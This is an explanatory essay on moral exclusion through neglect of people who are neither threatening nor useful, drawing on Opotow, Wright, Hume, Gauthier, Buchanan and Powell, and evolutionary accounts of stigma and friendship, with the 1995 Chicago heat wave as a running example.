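# Moral exclusion of people who are neither threatening nor useful

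## What does it mean to be excluded without being feared?

In social psychology, moral exclusion means treating people as outside the boundary within which moral rules and fairness apply. Psychologists also call that boundary the scope of justice. Philosophers more often speak of a moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts for their own sake. Much of the writing on moral exclusion concerns genocide, war and prejudice, in which one group fears or hates another. A more scattered literature deals with people who are excluded because nobody with power has a reason to think about them.

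Two events show how exclusion without fear differs from persecution. During the Second World War, Nazi Germany hunted Jews across Europe, and officials such as Adolf Eichmann devoted trains, staff and years of work to finding and killing them. In July 1995, a heat wave killed more than 700 people in Chicago, many of them old, poor and living alone. Nobody wanted them dead, but often no one came to visit them and take them to a cool building, which would have saved many of them. The two events differ vastly in scale and guilt. They also differ in kind, because the persecutors thought about their victims constantly, while many of the people who died in Chicago had hardly crossed anyone's mind.

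The psychologist Susan Opotow (1990), in *Moral exclusion and injustice*, wrote that moral exclusion occurs when people perceive individuals or groups as outside the boundary in which moral values, rules and considerations of fairness apply. The excluded then appear as "nonentities, expendable, or undeserving", and harming or exploiting them seems acceptable or even just. She applied the term to cases ranging from discrimination to genocide. Calling people undeserving expresses a low opinion of them, but expendable people are those whose loss counts for little against some other aim, and nonentities are not noticed at all. The definition therefore covers much more than hatred. However, the consequences it lists are harm and exploitation, which on the face of it do not include failing to help.

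Later psychologists noticed that "moral exclusion" had come to cover two different beliefs. *Distinguishing two meanings of moral exclusion* separates the belief that moral principles do not apply to a group from the belief that denying the group good treatment is morally right. The philosopher Magdalena Środa describes something like the first in egalitarian moral theory, an "anthropological blindness" in which thinkers who valued equality often failed to notice that certain people existed.

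*Justice seems not to be for all*, a review of research on the scope of justice, lists three suspected reasons why people exclude a group from that scope. They may see the group as of little use, as a threat (a rival for resources, for instance), or as unlike themselves. Low usefulness and threat are separate items on that list, and Opotow's experiments on attitudes to a beetle are relevant to both. A weaker group can be useful to a stronger one or not, and threatening or not, which gives four possible positions.

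| | Useful to the powerful | Of little use to the powerful |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen as a threat** | African mineworkers in South Africa under white rule | Native Americans who resisted the loss of their land |
| **Not seen as a threat** | Children in bonded labour | Isolated old people in Chicago in 1995 (the position at issue here) |

The table sorts groups by perceived threat because perceived and actual threat can differ. The Jews of Europe posed no danger to Germany, but Nazi propaganda portrayed them as one. A harmless group can therefore end up in the upper row whenever someone finds it convenient to call it a threat. Membership in the lower right-hand cell is also a matter of degree. Chicago's old people had votes, and some had families, so they were close to that cell but not fully in it.

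### Telling four treatments apart

Deaths alone do not show whether a group suffered exploitation, hostile exclusion, incidental harm or neglect. Motives are a poor guide because observers judge them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes research by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to call a result intentional when they disapproved of it. People who are angry about deaths from neglect will therefore tend to see them as killing. It is safer to ask what the powerful would do if the facts changed, and the most informative change to consider is the group's departure.

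Exploiters would try to stop it. Feudal lords had the right to bring peasants back to the land by force, as the sociologist Erik Olin Wright notes in a draft chapter, *Marxist class analysis*. Wright (2000), in *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*, sets three conditions for exploitation:

1. The material welfare of the exploiters depends on reducing that of the exploited.
2. This dependence works by shutting the exploited out of some productive resource, such as land or capital.
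3. Shutting them out pays because it lets the exploiters appropriate their labour effort.

Wright uses the term "nonexploitative economic oppression" for cases where the first two conditions hold but the third does not. The advantaged group benefits from excluding the others but does not need them.

Wright's example is the treatment of indigenous peoples by European settlers, who took the land in both South Africa and North America. In South Africa they came to rely on indigenous labour, first on farms and later in mines. In North America they generally did not, and so, Wright argues, they could answer resistance with genocide. He cites the American folk saying that the only good Indian is a dead Indian and observes that no such saying exists about workers or slaves, whose masters need them alive. He also repeats a remark attributed to the economist Joan Robinson, that the one thing worse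 for workers under capitalism than being exploited is not being exploited. The comparison cannot prove his point, because the two regions differed in much besides labour, but the mechanism is plausible. Workers always keep some control over how hard they work, so an employer or slaveowner has to pay for supervision or find ways to win consent. This gives workers leverage, meaning the power to burden those who ignore their interests. Wright was answering the sociologist Aage Sørensen, who saw little point in the third condition, since settlers and Native Americans had opposed interests with or without it. That is true, but it overlooks how the settlers' need for labour affects what they do next.

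The test also needs to specify what the people leaving take with them. The economist John Roemer, whose version Wright reports, imagines workers leaving capitalism with their per-head share of the capital and asks whether they would gain and the capitalists would lose. This matters because the powerful can have no use for a group but still want what it has. Most settlers would have lost little if Native Americans had gone away and left the land behind, but they would have lost what they came for if Native Americans had somehow taken it with them.

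People who practise hostile exclusion would welcome the departure of those they exclude and would spend money to bring it about. In the worst cases departure is not enough, as when German officials deported Jews from countries to which they had already fled. In the ethics of self-defence, the philosopher Jonathan Quong draws a similar distinction between opportunistic killing, which uses a bystander as a tool for survival, and eliminative killing, which removes a threat. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) disputes his view that this difference explains when killing is permissible. Whether or not it does, it matches the difference between exploiting people and wanting to be rid of them.

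Harm is incidental when the powerful would act the same way if the victims weren't there. A company that floods a valley for a reservoir would still flood it if nobody lived there, and with less trouble. Philosophers often illustrate the distinction with two bombers. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's resolve, so his plan would fail if the city were empty. The tactical bomber aims to hit a military target, so his plan would still work. According to the Stanford entry, Warren Quinn calls the terror bomber's conduct direct agency, because he involves the victims in order to profit from their involvement. In indirect agency, the agent has no such purpose for them, but the harm can be just as great and the agent can still be to blame. The review of the scope of justice contrasts the public mourning for the victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the much fainter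 sympathy for those killed in the war in Afghanistan, about 40,000 by a count that the review acknowledges may be too high. Similarly, Opotow (1994) writes in *Predicting Protection* that people who place the natural world outside the scope of justice see its depletion as acceptable and inevitable.

A group is neglected when its departure would make almost no difference to the powerful. They might not notice for some time, or might notice only that a small expense had gone. Neglect and incidental harm both lack an intention to hurt, but the reservoir company causes harm, whereas those who neglect a group allow it to come to harm from heat, hunger or disease. The Stanford entry warns against confusing the distinction between causing and allowing harm with the distinction between intending and merely foreseeing it, and people often confuse the two when they talk loosely about "indifference".

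The departure test can fail to distinguish neglect from hostility, because a government that pays relief to a group it does not hate may still be pleased to see the claimants leave. A further test is how the government responds when an outsider offers to feed or house the group at the outsider's own expense. A hostile government refuses the help or accepts it only under pressure, while a merely neglectful one has no reason to object. Blocking aid is therefore evidence of hostility, or at least of some purpose that the suffering serves, in a way that failing to provide aid is not.

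### Hume's weak creatures and justice as reciprocity

Philosophers came to the same problem by asking why anyone owes anyone justice. David Hume answered that justice is useful. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines conditions under which rules of property and fairness would lapse because they served no purpose. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need to divide goods. If a besieged city were starving, the rules could no longer preserve its people, who would seize whatever might keep them alive. If everyone cared for strangers as for themselves, promises and fences would be pointless.

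He then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never, whatever the provocation, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He argues that the laws of humanity would oblige us to give them "gentle usage", but strictly speaking we would not be bound by justice towards them, and they could hold no property against us. Only compassion and kindness would limit what we did to them. As before, he reasons that rules restraining this power would be useless because no inconvenience ever follows from exercising it.

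Hume's creatures are harmless but useful. They obey commands and hand over whatever their masters want, which puts them in the same cell of the table as children in bonded labour. Economically superfluous people, whose labour, spending and taxes the powerful can do without, are worse off. Hume's argument applies to them too, since it depends only on the inability to retaliate, but their masters lack even the slaveowner's motive for keeping them alive. Their only protection is gentle usage, and Hume's next paragraph gives grounds for doubting that they would receive it. He writes that their superiority over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He adds that women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery, commonly won a share of rights through social skill and charm, a kind of leverage that is consistent with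 his principle.

Scholars dispute how much Hume meant by the passage. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls it controversial. Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), notes that Hume's earlier *Treatise* had made justice depend on moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, and that rough equality of power was a condition he added later. She objects that people can hold rights under rules they had no part in making, as children do. On her charitable reading, Hume meant only that the weak cannot depend on the rules of the strong to protect them. This is a prediction rather than a claim about what the strong owe the weak, and it is much harder to dismiss.

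David Gauthier built the modern contractarian version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that moral constraints are those that rational people, each pursuing their own ends, would accept because everyone gains from mutual restraint. Others gain nothing from such a bargain with a person who has nothing to offer and no means of disruption. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities therefore fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit. He found the old an easier case because they had earned their care through earlier work. That reasoning would not cover a generation that had never worked because machines did everything.

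In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan grouped such theories under the name "justice as reciprocity". They grant claims of justice only to those who can contribute to cooperation or, in the more self-interested versions, disrupt it. He contrasted them with "subject-centred justice", which bases a person's standing on their own characteristics, such as having needs or the capacity to lead a life, whether or not these benefit anyone else. He argued that whether people can contribute depends partly on the scheme of cooperation around them. Someone who cannot read could contribute fully on a medieval farm but would be close to unemployable in an office. The choice of scheme therefore helps determine who counts as a contributor, and that choice can be just or unjust. A theory based only on who contributes cannot be used to judge that choice, because it applies only once a scheme is in place.

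The main reply to Hume and Gauthier is that moral standing need not depend on bargaining power. Most people already believe this about infants. John Rawls argued in 1963 that justice is owed to those capable of a sense of justice, which does not require any power to retaliate or to benefit others. Martha Nussbaum later objected that this test still leaves out people with severe cognitive disabilities. A contractarian can answer that productive people love their children and disabled relatives and will bargain on their behalf. But this does not protect people who have lost their advocates, or whose advocates are as powerless as they are.

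Subject-centred justice seems the stronger account of what the powerful owe, but the powerful may not act on it once nothing compels them to. Wright traced the leverage of the exploited to the fact that human beings, unlike robots, keep some control over their own effort. If machines come to supply the effort, the exploited lose that leverage. Much then depends on whether the people and organisations that own or direct the most capable AI systems hold a subject-centred morality and live by it.

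The first question is whether neglect is a distinct form of moral exclusion, with its own causes, or only a milder form of the exclusion that fear produces. Buchanan and Russell Powell's evolutionary model is meant to explain the fear-driven kind. The second is whether people whose labour AI has made dispensable are more likely to be neglected than to be met with hostility or given support.

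## What do threat-based evolutionary models say about people who pose no threat?

Most evolutionary accounts of morality begin with small foraging groups in the Pleistocene. Groups whose members shared food, punished cheats and fought side by side outlasted groups that did not, so the dispositions behind such behaviour spread. Generosity to outsiders brought no comparable benefit and could be dangerous. Writers whom Buchanan and Powell call "evoconservatives" infer that human nature tightly limits how far the moral circle can grow. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell accept much of this history but reject the inference. They argue that people evolved a capacity for both exclusive and inclusive moralities, and that which one develops depends largely on whether people grow up among signs of threat.

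### From water fleas to moral circles

The model starts with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to build, so fleas that grow it only where predators are likely do better across a range of environments than fleas that always or never grow it. Biologists call such a trait adaptively plastic, meaning that how it develops depends on cues from the organism's surroundings.

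On Buchanan and Powell's central hypothesis, exclusivist morality, like the armour, develops only in response to certain cues. These are cues that in the past went with four dangers from outsiders: attack, exploitation, competition for resources and disease. A group that distrusts all its neighbours loses chances to trade with them, marry them or form alliances, and it gets into more fights. Groups that could adjust to their circumstances would therefore have done better than groups that were always hostile. This holds only if conditions were friendly fairly often in the ancestral environment. The evidence that they were is indirect, and consists of signs of long-distance trade in the Pleistocene and the frequency of marriage and military alliances between groups of modern hunter-gatherers.

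Unlike fleas, people learn much of what they believe about a neighbouring group from others, which saves them the risk of finding out for themselves but also spreads false alarms. People also tend to err on the side of alarm, which selection would have favoured because, in the ancestral environment, taking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while the opposite mistake meant only a missed opportunity. Buchanan and Powell connect this with work by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who found that people readily generalise from one outsider's violence to the whole group, but not in the same way from one outsider's kindness.

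Buchanan and Powell call the mechanism a toggle but suggest that a dial may be a better image, since moralities can be more or less inclusive, and can be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others. They also say that nobody knows the developmental pathway by which cues of threat produce an exclusive morality. Their evidence is that such cues and exclusive moralities tend to occur together. For instance, the evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that xenophobic and authoritarian attitudes are stronger in countries with more infectious disease. This fits the model, but countries with a lot of disease also tend to be poor and badly governed, and the correlation alone doesn't show which of these factors matters most.

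Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, objects that the water flea is not the best comparison. A flea's form is settled for good during a short period early in life, whereas the argument would work better if people could switch between moralities throughout their lives. She seems right, because if childhood fixed people's moral outlook, adults who had grown up in safety would stay generous through a later crisis, and propaganda would work mainly on the young. Clarke also doubts that exclusive morality needs an innate basis, since the same evidence is consistent with a wholly cultural origin. That dispute matters less here, because a cultural account would still have to explain what makes people exclude others.

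From the model Buchanan and Powell draw three hypotheses:

1. Inclusive morality is a luxury good. It is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of the ancestral environment.
2. Gains in inclusion can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have returned.
3. Ordinary cognitive biases and poor social practices for spreading knowledge can lead people to believe this falsely, especially when someone with power or prestige gains from the belief.

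For the first, they point out that moral concern for slaves and animals became common only recently, roughly alongside the rise in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. For the second, they cite research finding that racism and xenophobia increased during severe economic downturns and that distrust of outsiders grew where states had collapsed. Nazi Germany is their main example of the third. A manual told German schoolteachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. In a milder example, some American politicians blame lost factory jobs on foreigners' unfair trade practices and leave out automation, replacing an impersonal cause with an enemy.

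Buchanan and Powell describe this sort of propaganda as a back-handed tribute to moral progress, because agitators would have no need to call anyone vermin if most people did not already think that human beings deserve basic consideration. This argument holds for violence but not for neglect, since people do not have to be persuaded that a group is subhuman before they leave it without help. The absence of dehumanising propaganda is therefore little evidence that a harmless group is being looked after.

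### Does the absence of threat bring people into the circle?

A reader could conclude from the model that harmless people are safe, because all the cues that trigger exclusion are signs of danger. An earlier article, Buchanan and Powell's *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), likewise presents exclusivist morality as a response to cues of threat from outside groups. In a sympathetic review of the book, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) similarly say that the moral circle shrinks when conditions are or seem threatening, and can expand when they are secure. Their summary does not separately address people whom nobody fears or thinks about.

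Whether this is a fair complaint depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. Buchanan and Powell say that they are looking only for important necessary conditions of inclusive moral progress, meaning conditions without which it does not happen. Their claim about threat therefore has this form:

*If people widely hold an inclusive morality, then they perceive little threat.*

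If inclusion needs security, an inclusive morality will not be widespread where people perceive a great deal of threat. But security may not be enough to produce inclusion, so a safe, rich society that ignores its harmless poor does not refute the claim.

However, the trouble comes from Buchanan and Powell's stronger claim that the exclusivist response develops *only when* people detect cues of threat. This would make the absence of threat sufficient for inclusion if the toggle had just two positions, so that anyone not excluded was included, but they do not hold that it does. They mostly use "exclusivist" for antipathy, distrust and aggression, and people can lack all of these towards a group and still not care what happens to it. Similarly, a water flea without armour has avoided the burden of growing it, but we cannot infer from this how it treats other fleas.

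Buchanan and Powell acknowledge in several passages that less threat does not automatically produce deep forms of inclusion, because for most of history people's attitudes to outsiders would have followed strategic self-interest. They think that favouritism towards one's own group is evolutionarily older than hostility towards others and varies less with circumstances. This favouritism leads to serious discrimination even where there is no hostility. Favourable environments "create a space" for inclusion but "do not ensure it". Other requirements include better communication and transport, ways of taking another person's perspective, better moral reasoning, and incentives to cooperate with strangers, which markets above all provide.

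Buchanan and Powell's evidence on markets comes from experiments by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, and if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. People from societies with well-developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly, whereas people from societies without them often had few qualms about very unequal divisions. Buchanan and Powell conclude that market relations teach people to see strangers as possible partners, and that without such relations strangers are "feared at worst and disregarded at best".

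That phrase is the closest the book comes to describing neglect, and it answers the crudest version of the complaint. But the ultimatum game is weak evidence about people without leverage. The stranger in the game can refuse an offer, which costs the proposer money, so a generous offer may come from prudence as much as from fairness. The results suggest that markets encourage fair dealing with people who can refuse, but do not show how the same proposers would treat someone who could not.

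Put together, these passages imply at least four attitudes towards an outside group, although Buchanan and Powell never set them out this way.

| Circumstances | Likely attitude to the group |
|---|---|
| Signs of threat | Fear, disgust or hostility |
| No threat, but nothing to gain from cooperation | Disregard |
| No threat, and something to gain from cooperation | Fair dealing, largely from self-interest |
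| No threat, general security and wealth, and a culture of moral argument | Concern for the members' own sake |

Economically superfluous people who frighten nobody could belong in the second or the fourth row, and the model does not determine which. Under the model, people are disregarded when neither danger nor advantage gives anyone a reason to pay attention to them. This would explain why a distant tribe never received any concern, but it less easily explains how people who were once inside the moral circle, as workers, customers and fellow citizens, could drop out of it without anyone coming to fear them.

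The second hypothesis may leave room for a loss of concern without threat. Buchanan and Powell include the absence of markets and other institutions for mutual gain among the conditions that favoured exclusion in the ancestral environment. Taken literally, this means that a group that falls out of the economy has returned to one of those conditions, even if the surrounding society is rich, healthy and at peace. Buchanan and Powell do not draw this conclusion, and the main cases of erosion they discuss (Nazi propaganda, the aggressive nationalism behind the Second World War, and eugenics) all work through fear. They have not described how concern would be lost without a threat.

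In a later chapter, *How the Moral Community Evolves*, Powell, Mikhalevich and Buchanan (2021) discuss evolved biases that distort people's judgements of who has moral standing. People tend to deny standing, or give lower status, to beings that arouse disgust or fear, but also to those that seem less similar to themselves, less attractive or less individualised. A stranger can seem all three of these without alarming anyone, so Buchanan and Powell now accept that low moral status can arise without threat. These biases concern how someone looks to others, not whether that person is useful. A bias against people who aren't useful would have to come from a different theory, such as partner choice, in which people select associates for the benefits they expect from them.

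### Concern for people who cannot retaliate

If disregard is what outsiders with nothing to offer would normally get, then it is the existence of concern for them that needs explaining. Buchanan and Powell call this the "inclusivist anomaly". They list four features of present-day morality that natural selection would not lead anyone to expect:

1. Many people think it wrong to be cruel to animals, for the animals' sake.
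2. Many hold that a moral rule must apply to everyone alike unless there is a relevant difference between them, and that race or sex is not such a difference.
3. Many believe that all human beings have rights simply as human beings.
4. Many recognise the moral standing of people who neither pose a threat nor contribute to cooperation.

The fourth feature is directly relevant to superfluous people because it means that people can feel concern for others whom they neither fear nor benefit from. Buchanan and Powell think this concern is real, since many countries spend considerable sums on the legal rights of disabled and elderly people. They write that a nation could perhaps raise its productivity by withdrawing support from some disabled people. On a purely strategic view of morality, that would be a good reason to do it, but they note that people do not regard it as a morally acceptable one.

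Buchanan and Powell consider several ways in which evolution might explain the anomaly of inclusive morality. Generosity to strangers could be a display of vigour to attract mates, like a peacock's tail, but nobody has shown that it brings enough success in mating to outweigh its disadvantages. It could be a by-product of the ordinary capacities for empathy and reasoning, but human beings had those for at least tens of thousands of years before inclusive morality became common, and a by-product should not take so long to appear. Modern media could also be triggering empathy that evolved for companions in the same group. Buchanan and Powell reply that closeness does not reliably produce empathy, because many killers in the Rwandan genocide used machetes, often on their own neighbours.

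Their own explanation is a capacity they call open-ended normativity, the ability to reflect on moral rules, revise them and act on the revised rules even when doing so reduces reproductive success. This names the capacity more than it explains when people use it, and they acknowledge that they do not yet have a good account of the conditions under which people exercise it effectively.

The most serious rival explanation is that people include outsiders when doing so benefits them. Buchanan and Powell attribute this view to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, author of *The Ethical Project* (2011). As they read him, ethics exists to repair failures of altruism that cause trouble within a group, and the moral circle grows when people bring in outsiders who could be useful partners or dangerous enemies. Kitcher argues that large inequalities cannot last long now that technology has given the poor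 and oppressed new means of violent retaliation. This is close to Hume's argument about the weak creatures, except that Kitcher's poor can retaliate, so it is prudent to include them.

Buchanan and Powell make two objections to threat-based models. The first is that the growth of concern for animals does not fit, because animals cannot organise reprisals and people still profit from exploiting them. They report Kitcher's suggestion that domestic animals have become members of an enlarged cooperative society, and take it as a sign of how closely his theory is tied to cooperation. Their second objection is that ignoring the world's poorest people mainly harms those people and does not appear to put rich countries at any great disadvantage. Terrorism or some other form of "blowback" is possible, but its link to this neglect is too uncertain to support a worldwide expansion of moral concern.

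The second objection Buchanan and Powell raise describes hundreds of millions of people who pose little danger to the rich, and whose interests the rich can discount with almost no harm to themselves. It succeeds in showing that inclusion brings no advantage. But it is also awkward for Buchanan and Powell, because it shows that societies can become wealthy and more secure than any before them without including these people.

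Kitcher's view seems to fail as a complete account of what has happened, for the reasons they give. It may still be right about some cases, since a government that fears unrest has a reason to make concessions whatever its moral outlook. The disagreement matters for people who lose their leverage. If the moral circle grew because excluded people could retaliate, they should expect to lose their gains once they no longer can. The gains could survive if the circle grew because people came to value others for their own sake, provided that people keep those values and keep paying for the institutions that express them.

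Buchanan (2020), in a *Précis* of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, again rejects the claims that the moral circle widens because cooperation widens or because disadvantaged groups cause disruption. He adds his own idea of surplus reproductive success. Human beings became so good at reshaping their surroundings that morality no longer had to serve reproduction, and this made inclusion possible. He says that mass literacy, greater material well-being and a culture of giving reasons also had to be in place. Even so, explaining how people became able to include others does not explain why they chose to.

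### Three lines of criticism

*Butchering Benevolence* (Sauer, 2019) argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to their opponents. If inclusive attitudes flourish only where life is safe and prosperous, they will be missing from the poor and violent places that need them most, and evolutionary conservatives will be right about those places. Sauer thinks exclusion comes less from a lack of empathy than from revulsion and aggression. His first remedy is therefore to remove disgust towards marginalised people, which he thinks could achieve as much as trying to make everyone more compassionate. His second is to rely on institutions that secure decent treatment however people feel.

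The first remedy suits hostile exclusion but does little for neglect, because people feel no disgust towards someone they don't notice. Buchanan and Powell's own account of the British campaign against slavery suggests that Sauer underestimates the problem of indifference. The abolitionists had to fight racist beliefs, but they also had to rouse people who were not deeply racist and ignored slavery. To counter the racist beliefs, they organised speaking tours in which freed slaves showed audiences that they were rational. To arouse sympathy, they circulated drawings to inform people about conditions on slave ships that they had been able to ignore.

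The second remedy is more promising for people without leverage. Sympathy is a poor basis for supporting large numbers of them. Sauer cites studies of compassion fade, in which concern drops steeply as soon as there is more than one person to help. A pension required by law does not depend on anyone's feelings towards the recipient. But somebody has to pass such a law, fund it and keep it in place. People who cannot defend the institutions they depend on need others to do so, and it is still unclear why those others would. Buchanan and Powell would presumably mostly agree with Sauer, since they write that institutions can encourage people to treat strangers well even when they feel little love for them.

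A gloomier criticism concerns altruism itself. Sauer mentions Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu as more pessimistic about moral progress without human enhancement, and such pessimists can find support in Buchanan and Powell's book. Buchanan and Powell accept that selection would have confined sympathy mostly to members of one's own group, and they write that altruism and exclusivism seem to be "two sides of the same adaptive coin". If altruism is parochial in this way, removing the threat from outsiders removes a reason to harm them without supplying a reason to help them, so the model would explain peace between groups but not concern for outsiders. Buchanan and Powell have to answer that reflection and institutions supply that concern, as they evidently have for some people in some countries. But then a society has to keep producing concern for outsiders and cannot count on evolved sympathy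 to do it.

The remaining objection is about why wider inclusion should count as progress. On a relational view of morality, obligations come from relationships, such as those between parents and children, friends, or members of a community that shares its burdens. A person who holds this view can accept everything Buchanan and Powell say about fleas, threat and plasticity, because it shows only that people can adopt an inclusive morality, not that they should. Relatedly, Brownstein and Kelly say that special concern for family, friends and neighbourhood is not in itself corrupt and is central to a good life. Buchanan and Powell agree that more inclusion is not always better and that special ties deserve their due.

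How well a relational morality protects people with no useful connection to the powerful depends largely on which relationships count. If shared citizenship creates obligations, the protection can be strong. If only active cooperation does, someone might say sincerely and without malice that these people are owed nothing because nobody has dealings with them. The argument for subject-centred justice has to prove this person wrong, because an evolutionary model cannot.

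### Dependants as free-riders

A defender of the threat model could also reply that supposedly harmless people do pose a threat in the relevant sense. Buchanan and Powell include "social parasites" among the dangers of the ancestral environment. These are outsiders who join a group and weaken it by taking a share without contributing or by not following its norms. Clarke also counts free-riding among the signals in their model. Someone who lives on public support and can offer no work in return might set off the same threat response. People would then exclude dependants because they see them as a threat, and the model would already explain the exclusion.

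Eugenics shows that people who pose no threat can still be morally excluded. The eugenicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries spoke of "useless eaters" who would consume resources and give nothing back. Buchanan and Powell describe their elaborate calculations, such as the estimate in a 1926 *Eugenics Catechism* of what the Jukes, a real family under an invented name, would cost society if they went on having children. The targets were members of the eugenicists' own society, often poor or disabled, and hardly in a position to harm anyone.

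But besides pointing to the cost, the eugenicists claimed that poverty and crime were hereditary, that people with bad genes were having more children than everyone else, that charity and the welfare state were making this worse, and that civilisation would collapse unless somebody stopped it. If a dependent person were automatically a threat cue, most of these claims would have been unnecessary. That the eugenicists made them anyway suggests that a burden frightens people when they believe it is growing out of control, and that a small, stable burden may not frighten anyone.

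Buchanan and Powell's first hypothesis is that economic growth made inclusion easier, partly by lowering the cost of sharing with strangers. By the same reasoning, dependants should look less like parasites as a society grows richer, unless someone has an interest in exaggerating what they cost. The free-rider response also depends on someone taking something, so it could explain why people resent a claimant, but not why an old woman who has asked her neighbours for nothing dies in a hot flat.

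The model also predicts nothing about dependants if any burden counts as a threat, because it can then explain whatever happens to them. Buchanan and Powell anticipate a general complaint that no single observation could falsify their theory, and reply that philosophers of science no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard. Even if they are right, there should be some evidence that people perceive a threat besides the exclusion that this perception is supposed to explain. People who see dependants as parasites should show anger or disgust towards them, support measures to get rid of them, and perhaps object even when a charity offers to pay. If people show none of these reactions and dependants still go without help, disregard is the better explanation.

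## Could evolution have made people indifferent to those with nothing to offer?

Several evolutionary psychologists explain disregard by the limits on people's time and food. In a small foraging band, someone who fed or nursed one companion often could not do the same for another. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who chose their associates carefully, and those with little to offer could go without help even if nobody feared them.

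Kurzban and Leary (2001) set out a detailed version of this idea in *Evolutionary Origins of Stigmatization*. They define stigma by behaviour, whereas earlier theorists had mostly treated it as a low opinion of someone. In their definition, people stigmatise a group when they agree that some characteristic of its members is a reason to avoid or exclude them. Kurzban and Leary propose that three separate sets of adaptations lie behind this behaviour, each of which solved a different problem of living among other people.

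| Adaptation | Targets | Expected emotion | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding poor exchange partners | Cheats, unpredictable people and people with little to offer | Anger at cheats | Punishing cheats, avoiding the others |
| Joining coalitions that exploit outsiders | Members of rival or subordinate groups | Fear, and probably hatred | Keeping resources from them and extracting labour or sex |
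| Avoiding parasites | People who look or act diseased | Disgust | Keeping a physical distance |

Only the avoidance of poor exchange partners fits people who are both harmless and unhelpful. A coalition can exploit a group only if the group has something to take, and parasite avoidance is a response to signs of disease. Kurzban and Leary write of people with "poor prospects", who have nothing of value to trade and probably never will. Their likely examples are people who are poor, infirm, elderly or short of social connections. People also have time for only so many friends, so someone with a full social life will expect more of a newcomer than a lonely person will.

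Kurzban and Leary expect people to want cheats to suffer, because a cheat has taken a benefit without giving anything in return, but merely to avoid someone who cannot reciprocate. Buchanan and Powell's threat toggle does not explain this distinction between hostility and disregard. The same distinction appears in the table, where Kurzban and Leary name an emotion for cheats, for outsiders and for the diseased but none for people with poor prospects. They come closest in a footnote on pity, which suggests that a person in trouble can be a good one to help because a small gift is worth a lot to someone who has little. Once recovery looks hopeless, however, they suggest that further help brings no return. They think this might explain why people with more serious illnesses tend to face more stigma.

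In practice the three adaptations may overlap. Kurzban and Leary expect parasite avoidance, like the wariness of strangers in Buchanan and Powell's model, to err on the side of alarm, so unusual looks or movements that have nothing to do with disease can trigger it. They describe two chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, Pepe and McGregor, who moved awkwardly because of polio. The other chimpanzees seemed frightened of them and kept away, and some attacked McGregor. People could likewise react with disgust or even violence to a frail or disabled person who poses no danger.

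Declining someone's company is also different from placing them outside the moral circle. Most people turn down many possible friendships without thinking it acceptable to let those people starve. The difference would have been much smaller in a foraging band, where companions supplied all the food and nursing, so a person nobody chose might not survive an illness. In a country with hospitals and pensions, people can pay for the care of strangers they would never choose as friends. A dislike of poor exchange partners therefore predicts neglect mainly where help depends on personal ties. Kurzban and Leary themselves say that stigma is not inevitable, and point out that parents nurse contagious children and that political institutions enforce egalitarian ideals.

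### The banker's paradox

*Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) begins with the familiar complaint that banks lend only to people who do not need the money. A banker has limited funds and has to make a profit overall. The people who most desperately need a loan are the least likely to repay it, so the banker turns them away.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that our ancestors faced the same problem. A forager deciding whether to help a companion would have benefited from considering whether the companion was willing and able to return the favour, and whether the same effort would bring more if spent on someone else. A companion who died, became permanently disabled or left the group could return nothing. Selection might therefore have led to the "hardhearted abandonment" of people in certain kinds of need.

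But a person in need can still be a good investment. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes a moment, and afterwards he is as capable as ever. He may even be a better person to help than someone who is safe, since the same effort is worth more to him. Nursing a companion through months of a life-threatening disease takes far more effort, and the patient may die anyway. By this reasoning, we would expect people to help readily in short emergencies but be slow to help with lasting incapacity. This reluctance would not require any ill will towards the incapacitated.

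In answer to the paradox, Tooby and Cosmides propose that people can protect themselves by becoming hard to replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hunter brings a family ten units of benefit a month and a healer brings six. If the hunter dies, the family loses only one unit, because other hunters can supply the other nine. Nobody else can do the healer's work, so the family loses all six units if she dies. The family therefore has more reason to save the healer, even though the hunter does more for them.

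A person can therefore become vulnerable without becoming less capable. A docker may unload ships as well as ever, but he becomes replaceable once a crane can do the same work. In Tooby and Cosmides's argument, what matters is how much others would lose if he disappeared, and that is now almost nothing.

If the paradox was a serious problem for our ancestors, people should have evolved ways to deal with it. Tooby and Cosmides predict that people will want others to value them as individuals, cultivate skills that their companions lack, prefer groups where those skills are scarce, and resent newcomers who have the same skills. They knew of no experiments on these traits, so they cited everyday observations, such as that people praise others as irreplaceable and complain that modern mass societies make them feel anonymous. These observations are weak evidence, because people who simply wanted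 status or affection would behave in much the same way.

The other protection is a true friend, whom Tooby and Cosmides describe as someone deeply engaged in one's survival and welfare. Kurzban and Leary explain how such a friendship could grow. If Ann values Ben because his activities happen to benefit her, she will look after him. Her survival is then good for Ben, so he has a reason to value her, and each person's concern strengthens the other's. Tooby and Cosmides call a hunter-gatherer with few or no such friends "extremely vulnerable to the volatility of events" (quoted in Skepticblog 2009). Many of the old people who died in Chicago in 1995 were in this position.

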